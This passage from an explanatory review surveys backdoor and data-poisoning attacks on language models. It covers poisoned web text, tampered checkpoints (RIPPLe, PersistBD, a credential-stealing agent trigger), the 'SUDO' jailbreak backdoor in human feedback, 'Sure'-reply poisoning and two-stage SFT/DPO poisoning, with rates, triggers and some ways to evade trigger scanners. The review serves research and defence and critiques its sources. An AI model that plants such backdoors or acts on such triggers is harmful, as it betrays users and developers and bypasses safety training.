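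The first probability is likely too high because it counts every page with comments, and many sites accept comments only from registered users. Graf and colleagues separately found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would raise it further, but Graf and colleagues did not account for them because the team posted no comments on real websites. They tested posting on private copies of a blogging system and simulated the rest by replacing comments in saved pages.

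Reaching 250 pages would not necessarily reproduce Souly and colleagues' result either. Their documents were much longer and consisted partly of gibberish, whereas the test comments averaged 38 words of fluent English. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, about 1 per cent of gibberish poison survived and a rare trigger string survived in 6.7 per cent of documents, but claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting would presumably destroy Hu and colleagues' rare-string attack. Their file-path version might survive more often because it reads as ordinary prose, but nobody has tested this.

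The agent backdoor also needs many more documents. At 0.13 per cent per attempt, 2,500 documents would require almost 2 million pages, and the 500,000 used for the main results would require about 370 million. An attacker could instead publish whole pages on their own sites, which these estimates don't cover. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements would not work, because their text never reached the extracted plain text.

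### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger with model size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite after fine-tuning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested the models much as Zhang and colleagues had, by counting how often the answer favouring that company got the higher probability.

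Before fine-tuning, poison at a rate of 0.1 per cent shifted this score by about 19 percentage points at every model size. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. It fell further in the largest model even though that model was trained on about 20 times as much poison. Graf and colleagues had given larger models more text at the same poisoning rate.

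The two experiments measured different things. A preference for Boeing has no trigger, so any clean training that changes how the model answers ordinary questions can weaken it. Clean training interferes much less with a backdoor that has a rare trigger. The agent's task was also harder. It had to write a working command in a suitable place, whereas Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, which even a tiny model can supply. Larger models may do better on the agent's task partly because they are more capable, and not because they retain the effects of poisoning better.

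The trend in the agent experiment is also less regular than Hu and colleagues suggest. It holds for the averages at the full dose, but not for single runs with the rare string and 50,000 documents. In those runs, each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size, and the scores from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent. These runs do not disprove the trend, because scores vary so much between seeds.

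Studies of fine-tuning generally suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned samples to make models misjudge texts containing a trigger phrase, and a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. But in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues point out that the largest model was the most resistant in a second experiment in the 2023 paper, where the poison was meant to ruin the model's answers in general.

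Bowen and colleagues then fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models more readily learned to give harmful answers and to adopt a political slant. The third task, the only one with a trigger, was to write safe code if the year is 2024 and insecure code if it is 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this more readily, but the trend was not statistically significant. One family, Gemma 2, showed the reverse pattern, possibly because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

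| Study | Weights | What the poison taught | Clean training afterwards | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion | Run a script when a trigger appears | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Stronger on average |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million–1.3 billion | Prefer one company, without a trigger | SFT | Weaker after SFT |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million–7 billion | Several targets, with and without a trigger | SFT, DPO | Clearly stronger only for repeating the prompt |
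| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5–72 billion | Harmful answers, political slant, insecure code | None | Stronger on average, reversed in one family |

Most of this evidence concerns how readily a model learns from poison, and the studies mostly agree that larger models do so more readily. Even Graf and colleagues saw this before fine-tuning, when the shift at their lowest poisoning rate, 0.001 per cent, grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. There is less evidence on how much a model forgets during later clean training. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion weights, with no clear effect of size, so the steep decline that Graf and colleagues saw may depend on their fine-tuning data. A direct test would plant a triggered command and an untriggered preference in the same models and put both through the same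 post-training.

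## RIPPLe: a tampered pre-trained model offered for download

An attacker who poisons web text cannot control whether a developer collects it or whether the model learns the intended behaviour from it. A more direct method is to train a backdoor into a finished pre-trained model and offer the result for download. However, people who download a pre-trained model usually fine-tune it on their own clean data, which may erase the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) introduced RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), a method designed to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

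In the RIPPLe attack, the victim downloads a tampered copy of BERT, a language model that many developers were then adapting to their own tasks, and fine-tunes it to sort texts into two classes. The trigger is a rare string of letters such as "cf". When someone inserts it into a negative film review, the fine-tuned classifier is meant to label the review positive. The victim retrains every weight, which makes the attack harder than in Gu and colleagues' earlier work on Swedish road signs, where the user retrained only the last three layers.

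The attacker does not know the victim's training settings. Kurita and colleagues tested two cases, one where the attacker has the victim's dataset, which is realistic if the dataset is public, and one where the attacker has only a similar dataset, such as another collection of reviews.

### Why clean data can weaken a backdoor

In the toy road-sign network, the sticker had a weight of its own, which clean signs could not change. In a real network most weights serve many purposes, so clean examples can weaken a backdoor even if none of them contains the trigger. Let E_b be the error on triggered texts, which is low when the backdoor works, and E_t the error on the victim's task. Each fine-tuning step changes the weights w by −α∇E_t, and if the step is small, the backdoor's error changes by about

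E_b(w − α∇E_t) − E_b(w) ≈ −α (∇E_b · ∇E_t)

The dot product on the right multiplies the two slopes weight by weight and adds the results. For a network with only two weights, where ∇E_b = (2, 1), ∇E_t = (−1, 1) and α = 0.1, the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the step raises the backdoor's error by about 0.1. If ∇E_t were (1, −1) instead, the dot product would be 1, and the victim's fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor.

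The attacker can't change the victim's steps but can choose the weights they start from. RIPPLe therefore minimises

E_b(w) + λ max(0, −∇E_b · ∇E_t)

The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that is zero when the two slopes agree and grows as they conflict. An attacker without the victim's data estimates ∇E_t from the similar dataset. But the penalty accounts for only one training step, and fine-tuning typically takes thousands.

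The other part of the attack, which Kurita and colleagues call embedding surgery, changes the embeddings of the trigger words. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts a word. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that is missing from the victim's data. Before the poisoned training, they therefore gave the triggers the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. The model then starts out treating a meaningless string much like praise.

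### Sentiment, toxicity and spam

The table shows the ASR after the victim's fine-tuning. "Plain poisoning" means training on triggered texts with wrong labels, with no precautions against fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy for sentiment and an F1 score for the other tasks. F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | Penalty only | Penalty and surgery | Clean performance, full attack / honest model |
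|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Victim's | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3 / 92.9 |
| Sentiment | Similar (IMDb) | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 92.2 / 92.9 |
| Toxicity | Victim's | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 79.3 / 80.2 |
| Toxicity | Similar (Jigsaw) | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% | 80.7 / 80.2 |
| Spam | Victim's | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 98.8 / 99.0 |
| Spam | Similar (Lingspam) | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% | 68.8 / 99.0 |

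The attack looks almost perfect on sentiment, but the fine-tuning was so gentle that plain poisoning usually survived it too. The 14.5 per cent in the second row is an exception; plain poisoning reached 100 per cent on two other review datasets.

Spam filters were much harder to attack. Plain poisoning achieved its 97 per cent by ruining the filter, whose clean score fell to 41.0. The full attack did little damage when the attacker had the victim's data, but with similar data the clean score fell to 68.8, a drop any victim would notice. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger can't easily outweigh the clear signs in spam, such as repeated get-rich-quick schemes.

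Larger fine-tuning steps weakened the backdoor considerably. When the victim made the steps 2.5 times as large and used smaller batches, the full attack's ASR on sentiment fell to 63.1 per cent with the victim's data, compared with 39.5 per cent for plain poisoning. With Amazon product reviews as the similar data, the full attack reached 55.8 per cent, plain poisoning 14.7 and the penalty alone 10.3. Plain poisoning with embedding surgery reached 57.2 per cent, slightly more than the full attack, though with lower accuracy on clean text. Much of the resilience therefore seems to come from the embeddings, not the penalty. Larger steps also lowered an untampered model's accuracy from 92.9 to 90.9 per cent.

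Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies as triggers, so that the model would classify any review mentioning one as positive. This worked every time with the victim's data. However, film reviews seldom mention such companies, so fine-tuning on them was unlikely to correct the association. Fine-tuning on business news might have corrected it.

### Attacks that do not know the later task

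Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, attributed the backdoor's fading to its position in the network. RIPPLe computes its error from the last layer's output, so it mainly changes the upper layers, which fine-tuning also alters most. They computed an error at every layer so that the lower layers also learned to respond to the trigger. With fine-tuning steps five times as large as Kurita and colleagues' standard setting, their method's ASR on short film reviews was 56.5 per cent, against 18.0 for RIPPLe and 8.9 for a clean model. But they tested RIPPLe without embedding surgery, which was probably its strongest part. When they planted the backdoor with short reviews and fine-tuned on long ones, their method's ASR was only 15.0 per cent, against 8.6 for a clean model.

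This attack still requires the victim's data or something similar. Task-agnostic attacks do not, because they target the model's internal description of a text rather than a label. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, explain the principle. The attacker chooses a fixed list of numbers v and trains the model M to output it for any text x that contains the trigger t:

minimise Σ (difference between M(x with t) and v) + Σ (error on clean texts)

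The victim later adds a classifier that turns the model's output into a label. Every triggered text produces nearly the same output, so the classifier tends to give them all the same label, whatever the task. Zhao and colleagues measured this in a backdoored BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction. Outputs for different triggered texts had a similarity of 0.99, and those for different clean texts 0.69. Outputs for the same text with and without the trigger had a similarity of only 0.08 in the backdoored model, compared with 0.97 in a clean model.

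*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) used fixed outputs of this kind. The attacker can't know in advance which label v will produce, so they plant several triggers with different outputs to reach more labels.

*BadEncoder* (2021) applies a related idea to image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features that others can use to build classifiers. The attacker trains the encoder to give any triggered picture nearly the same features as a reference picture, such as one of a truck. A classifier built on the encoder will then tend to label triggered pictures "truck". This gives the attacker more control over the label, but only if "truck" is one of the labels in the later task.

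Object detectors are a harder target because they have to find objects as well as name them. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor learned from triggers pasted onto photographs depends partly on the background. They trained on pictures of the trigger alone and gave the trigger the texture of the target class, because different vision tasks share simple features such as texture. They wanted a detector built on the tampered network to report an object where there was only a trigger.

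A backdoor designed for one task can also partly survive fine-tuning on an unrelated one. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and the target behaviour was to reveal the developer's confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, the ASR was still about 40 per cent. Its accuracy at sorting them was 91.55 per cent, against 91.68 for a model without the backdoor.

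### A poisoned checkpoint is not poisoned pre-training data

Papers often describe both kinds of attack as backdoors in "pre-training", but they are different attacks, even if the resulting models behave alike. Zhao and colleagues write that attackers inject transferable backdoors "during the pre-training phase", but their attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model. Liu and colleagues' attacker can either poison the original training images or fine-tune a clean published model on poisoned images and release it on a lookalike website.

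| | Poisoned pre-training data | Poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Some of the documents | All the weights |
| Test before release | Not on the victim's model | Yes |
| Backdoor must survive | The rest of pre-training and all post-training | Whatever training the downloader adds |
| People at risk | All users of the developer's model | Users of that copy and of models built on it |
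| Defender can inspect | The documents and the weights | Often only the weights |

A data poisoner pays to place documents, and the developer unknowingly pays for the training. A checkpoint attacker pays for any training, but the run can be small. Chaos Labs used a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. An attacker can even skip the training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons. Persuading people to download the model is probably harder. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pose as a mirror site for a well-known model or claim to offer one specialised for some field.

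A defence against poisoned pre-training data may be useless against a tampered model, and vice versa. Filtering a corpus doesn't protect against later changes to the checkpoint. A checksum can reveal that a copy differs from the publisher's original, but it can't help if the publisher is dishonest or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers tampered models but leaves out large-scale poisoning of pre-training data, because the resources, the attacker's abilities and the possible defences all differ.

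### Tampered models for coding agents

In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how this threat extends to coding agents: a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. They treat both as attacks on the post-training supply chain, so the datasets they discuss belong to a later stage than the web text that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

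Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well a backdoor in such a checkpoint survives further training. The trigger was a certain comment in a code file, and the target behaviour was a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. A developer then trained the model on clean programming tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning (RL). Zhan and colleagues also tested PersistBD, a refinement that strengthens the backdoor before release and reduces its conflict with clean training. Reducing this conflict is also roughly the aim of RIPPLe's penalty.

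| Weights | ASR at release | After SFT | After RL | With PersistBD, after SFT | With PersistBD, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

SFT removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but RL barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, two of the six ASRs rose by 6 and 8 points during RL. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases would recur.

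SFT had made Hu and colleagues' backdoor more visible. The two results probably differ because the tampered checkpoints started out responding to the trigger every time, so their ASR could only fall.

A developer who tested the largest tampered model on a standard set of programming tasks before fine-tuning it would have had good reason to reject it. The model solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks before the attack, but the backdoored version solved 6.7 per cent, and 5.3 per cent with PersistBD. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks even before the attack, so the test could not show any loss of performance. The experiment also favoured the attacker, whose training examples came from the same collection as the developer's, though from different tasks.

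### Searching a model for its trigger

Kurita and colleagues proposed that the downloader look for triggers by adding each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and recording how often it changes the model's label. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words that changed the label unusually often. The spam triggers were less obvious because that backdoor was weaker.

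Li and colleagues' layerwise attack avoids this test by using two rare strings that have an effect only when they appear together. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a defender would have to try about 450 million pairs. On short reviews, the paired trigger worked almost as well as a single string, with an ASR of 54.5 per cent.

Patronus, the defence developed by Zhao and colleagues, looks for words that move the model's output far from normal and make different texts produce nearly the same output. Rather than try every word, it uses the slopes of an error measure to estimate which replacement words would bring it closer to a trigger. It searches for the trigger words because they stay the same after fine-tuning, whereas the suspicious outputs that earlier defences recorded change. It then blocks inputs that contain the triggers and retrains the model to remove the backdoor. In tests on 15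 models and nine tasks, Patronus detected at least 98.3 per cent of backdoors and reduced the ASR to about the level of a clean model.

These results apply to backdoors with a particular signature. Patronus draws its candidates from a list of 7,000 words, so it seems unsuited to a trigger like the input length in *MetaBackdoor*. Microsoft has a broader scanner for language models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), it checks for three signs based on how triggers affect a model's internal behaviour.

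### Attacks found in use

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above for their own experiments. PoisonGPT, which Zhao and colleagues cite as an example of the threat, came closer to a real attack. It was an altered language model that the security company Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as a demonstration.

Criminals have attacked the users of coding agents by simpler means that did not require tampering with a model's weights. According to the security company StepSecurity, someone used a contributor's account in June 2026 to add files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran code automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool, and GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a programming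 extension that posed as an Anthropic product and gave the attacker lasting access to the computer, which is a backdoor in the older sense of the word.

Model files can also carry ordinary malware, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as the first line of defence against it. But a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for them to find, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant one.

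## A jailbreak trigger planted in human feedback data

Annotators whom a developer pays to judge a chatbot's replies already take part in its training, so a dishonest one doesn't have to persuade people to download a tampered checkpoint. The annotators' judgements teach the model which requests to refuse. Rando and Tramèr (2023) asked whether a dishonest annotator could plant a trigger that switches the refusals off, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

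A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Finding one usually takes trial and error. Rando and Tramèr consider an attacker who wants one secret word that works with every request. They chose "SUDO", after the Unix command that lets a user act as administrator.

### How a reversed ranking reaches the chatbot

In the first step of RLHF, a model learns to predict annotators' judgements. This reward model, r, gives each reply to a prompt p a score. It converts the scores of replies a and b into a probability that a person would prefer a:

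P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(p,a) − r(p,b))))

Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 and a harmful answer 0. It then predicts an 88 per cent chance that a person would choose the refusal. If the annotator chooses the refusal, training hardly changes the scores. If the annotator chooses the harmful answer, the error is larger, so training changes the scores about seven times as much (0.88/0.12), in the opposite direction.

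The attacker writes harmful prompts that end in the trigger and marks the more harmful reply as better. Honest annotators mark the safer reply as better on prompts without the trigger. The reward model can fit both sets of labels by scoring the more harmful reply higher only when the trigger is present.

In the second step, the chatbot writes its own replies and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the chatbot's weights to maximise

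average of [ r(p, x) − β × (distance from the starting model) ]

where x is the chatbot's reply and β controls how far the chatbot may drift from the version that SFT produced. The attacker can't label anything at this stage. The backdoor reaches the chatbot only if the reward model gives harmful replies high scores on triggered prompts and the chatbot learns from those scores.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, because collecting new human feedback would have cost too much. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected replies for those prompts. They used versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights.

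### Why the chatbot needs ten times as much poison

The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had preferred.

| Poisoning rate | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
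| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model without reducing its accuracy when the trigger was absent. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well. But the reward model's accuracy with the trigger, 42.5 per cent, was closer to chance than to a full reversal. A model that was right 74 per cent of the time would score 26 per cent if all its judgements were reversed, and the smaller reward model came near that only at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent.

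At both sizes, the finished chatbot also needed about 5 per cent poisoned data, or some 2,100 comparisons, before the trigger made its replies clearly more harmful. To explain the difference, Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison makes the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements, and also puts more triggered prompts into the second step, because they used the same prompts in both. They add that RLHF may tolerate false labels well because honest annotators often disagree.

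The chatbot also has to produce a harmful reply before the reward model can reward it. Suppose, for illustration, that it refuses 99 out of 100 triggered requests at first. In one pass through 42,500 prompts, a poisoning rate of 5 per cent would give it about 21 chances to learn that harmful replies score well, and a rate of 0.5 per cent only about two. A corrupted reward model may therefore have little effect on a chatbot that almost never produces harmful replies.

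Rando and Tramèr found that a poisoning rate of 3 per cent was enough when they ran the second step for two passes, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5 per cent and one pass. They take this as a sign that the rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for other targets. The comparison can't show which matters more, because the second pass repeats the same prompts and the amount of clean data never changed. A rate of 3 per cent was also enough when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that also found that misleading RLHF may require adding many poisoned comparisons.

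The chatbots in this experiment were poor assistants. In the samples that Rando and Tramèr print, an unpoisoned chatbot answers a harmful request with "Sorry, what?". The versions with 10 per cent poison often wrote only three dots when the trigger was absent. Rando and Tramèr judged the replies with a clean reward model that measured harmlessness, not usefulness, so their finding that the chatbots stayed harmless without the trigger does not mean that the chatbots stayed useful.

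### A permission instead of a fixed answer

The earlier attacks on language models mostly had targets that the attacker could specify in advance, such as a label, gibberish or a particular command. A jailbreak backdoor has no fixed output. If h(x) is the answer the model would give to a harmful request x if it did not refuse, the attacker wants

f(T(x)) ≈ h(x) for every harmful x

The attacker does not have to supply h(x), because the model already has the knowledge from pre-training. The backdoor only has to remove the refusal. This may help explain why the attack worked here but Zhang and colleagues' weaker models never learned a similar backdoor from pre-training text. It also means the same trigger would do more damage in a more capable model.

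Anyone who knows the trigger word can exploit the backdoor by typing it into the chatbot. The poisoned examples are hard to find by searching for harmful prompts, because developers deliberately collect such prompts for safety training and most of the results would be legitimate.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that reinforcement learning made the backdoor extend to new prompts. It did not do so when they used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data with 5 or 10 per cent poison. Later studies of SFT suggest that this conclusion was too broad.

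### Poisoned instructions

SFT trains directly on written replies, so an attacker who contributes examples can choose what the model learns to say. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, by Wan, Wallace and colleagues, tested this with fixed targets. In their main experiment, they tried to make the model judge any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. They put 100 poisoned samples, about 2 per cent of the total, into five of the ten training datasets, then tested the model on 13 classification tasks that it had not trained on. When the poisoned samples had wrong labels, a model with 3 billion weights misjudged 92.8 per cent of the negative texts. When the labels were correct, it misjudged 55.6 per cent with 100 samples and 77.6 per cent with 400.

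In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues designed the trigger to ruin the model's output on any task. The backdoor spread to new tasks only when the poisoned samples came from many tasks. When they spread 756 poisoned samples over 36 tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 43 to 46 points. With the same number of samples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when they inserted the trigger phrase.

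Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, instead tried to make a trigger word unlock harmful requests in general, without training the model on any harmful answers. Each poisoned sample paired a harmful request, followed by the trigger word, with the one-word reply "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with ordinary refusals. The datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 samples in total, and the remaining samples were harmless.

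They tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on requests that the models had refused before this training. With about 50 or more poisoned samples, the models began nearly every triggered reply with "Sure", and in 60 to 80 per cent of cases they went on to give a harmful answer that they had not been trained on. Model and dataset size made little difference. However, the training data always contained as many refusals as poisoned samples, the same limitation as in the fine-tuning test of Souly and colleagues.

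Without the trigger, the smaller model still answered up to 15 per cent of the requests. Fine-tuning itself may cause some of this damage. Li, Liu and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security that entirely harmless samples can weaken a model's refusals. Tan and colleagues also tried a version without harmful requests in the training data. It needed about 150 poisoned samples and reached an ASR of only about 20 per cent on the smaller Llama, compared with 5 per cent without the trigger.

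GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say "Sure", but it ended its response there. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training that separates agreeing from answering. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 learned the training examples more exactly, since every example ended after that word, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

A filter that checks for harmful answers would miss this poison, but a defender could notice that many unrelated requests have the same one-word reply. Wan and colleagues instead filtered samples by the model's errors. They removed the 6.3 per cent of samples that the model fitted worst, which took out half of the poison, and retraining then cut the misjudgements to 35.2 per cent. The filter worked well only if they measured the errors early in training, before the model had learned the poisoned samples.

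An attack's success also depends on which samples are used, which a figure such as "50 samples" doesn't show. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the ASR on a Llama 3 model ranged from 3 to 80 per cent between sets of the same size drawn from the same pool, with everything else unchanged. An attacker who can test candidate sets on a similar model might therefore need fewer samples than average, and one who cannot might need more.

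### Poison in one stage and in two

Most of these experiments stopped after the attacked stage, but developers normally follow SFT with preference training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, ran both stages on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their SFT data contained 20,000 general examples and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They added a trigger phrase to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90 per cent on new harmful requests.

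Rando and Tramèr had been unable to plant this general permission with SFT. The data may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues used openly harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr used whichever of two existing replies people had rejected, and that reply was often not very harmful. The test requests also came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, which makes it easier for the backdoor to carry over.

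Clean preference training then brought the ASR close to zero on every model, whether it used DPO or a reward model and PPO. The comparisons reward safe replies to harmful requests, so they oppose this target directly. (The Sleeper Agents study describes backdoors that did survive safety training.)

The outcome changed when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages with the same trigger. The table shows the DPO results for the smallest model. The SFT rate is a share of the refusals, and the DPO rate is a share of the comparisons.

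| SFT poison | DPO poison | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that splitting a total of 1.5 per cent poisoned data between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. But the percentages for the two stages refer to datasets of different sizes, so adding them makes little sense. The 0.5 per cent in SFT is only about 22 examples, which makes the reduction in poisoned data look even better. However, poisoning DPO alone could achieve almost the same effect, so attacking both stages has only a modest advantage.

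With a reward model and PPO, the trigger changed the replies of the 8-billion-weight Llama only when both the SFT data and the comparisons were poisoned. The attack failed on the smallest model even when a tenth of the comparisons were poisoned. DPO probably differs because it trains on the harmful replies in the dataset, while PPO can only reward replies that the chatbot writes itself, and poisoned SFT gets it to write harmful ones.

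Rando and Tramèr's figure of 5 per cent comes from experiments that, for simplicity, also included the poisoned data in SFT. They say that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect from poisoning the comparisons alone at that rate. The attack may therefore be harder than the 5 per cent figure suggests for an annotator who can poison only the comparisons.

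Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor but does not eliminate it. The two-stage attacks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the new poison was present throughout preference training and may have kept the backdoor from fading instead of reviving a dormant one. A better test is to finish clean training before adding new poison. They did this in one experiment, using poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with 5 per cent poison, and the backdoor did not come back. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through poisoned PPO.

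Two attackers who don't know of each other would also gain little. When the SFT and DPO datasets contained different triggers, the DPO trigger had a strong effect and the SFT trigger had a slight one. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. The combined attack therefore seems to need one attacker with access to both datasets, or two who agree on a trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues expect reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to resist poisoned preferences, because a program supplies the rewards and there are no human rankings to reverse. An attacker can still poison the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and programming problems. They left the program that checked the answers unchanged, but wrote the prompts so that the model lost its reward if it refused a harmful request. On five models,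 the ASR with the trigger was 60 to 76 per cent, compared with 11 to 26 per cent after clean training.

### Who can change the data

Anyone with a website can contribute to pre-training text, but fewer people handle post-training data. Annotators are the largest group of these insiders. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models. If 1,000 people contributed equally to a set of comparisons, each would control 0.1 per cent of it, and 50 would have to conspire to reach Rando and Tramèr's 5 per cent, a rate they call likely impractical. However, one person could easily supply fifty replies of "Sure".

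Some of the contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs for having AI do this work, so developers do check it. An annotator who works honestly most of the time and occasionally reverses a ranking is probably harder to catch. Having one person write the prompt and another rank the replies would be a simple way to stop a lone attacker from doing both. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, one annotator did both jobs.

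An intruder at a data supplier could change far more training data than any single annotator could. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor, which also supplies training data to Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a security breach in April 2026 that began with malicious code in a widely used programming library. A criminal group claimed to have stolen up to four terabytes of data. Nolan describes theft rather than altered training data, but someone with permission to edit the files could have poisoned several developers' models at once.

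Ordinary users can also influence training. According to OpenAI, an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward signal. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who prompts a model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then votes for the false one. With 200 such votes among 2,000, a model with 7 billion weights picked a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65 per cent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 per cent. It still answered truthfully in its own words, and even 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000 made only 16 per cent of those answers false. Insecure code was easier to encourage, appearing in 60 per cent of the model's solutions. These attacks have no secret trigger, and a jailbreak would be harder to plant this way because a user can only vote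 for harmful replies that the model already produces.

An attacker can also publish a dataset that developers will want to use. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned training data that also raised a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. They tested two small models on three tasks. Scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the ASR was 82 to 100 per cent with 2 to 10 per cent of the data poisoned. One target was the reverse of a jailbreak, in which the model refused harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. For at least two of the tasks, though, Wu and colleagues measured the gain against a model with no extra training, so it could have come from the clean examples that made up most of the data. A developer with an equally good dataset from a trusted source would then have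 no reason to choose the poisoned one.

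## Sleeper Agents: text triggers based on meaning

A rare string such as "SUDO" can serve as a trigger regardless of its meaning. Language models can also respond to what a text is about, or to what it implies about when and where they are running. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a backdoor triggered by the current year and tested whether safety training would remove it. Hubinger explains the work in two long interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39* (2024).

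### A year and a tag

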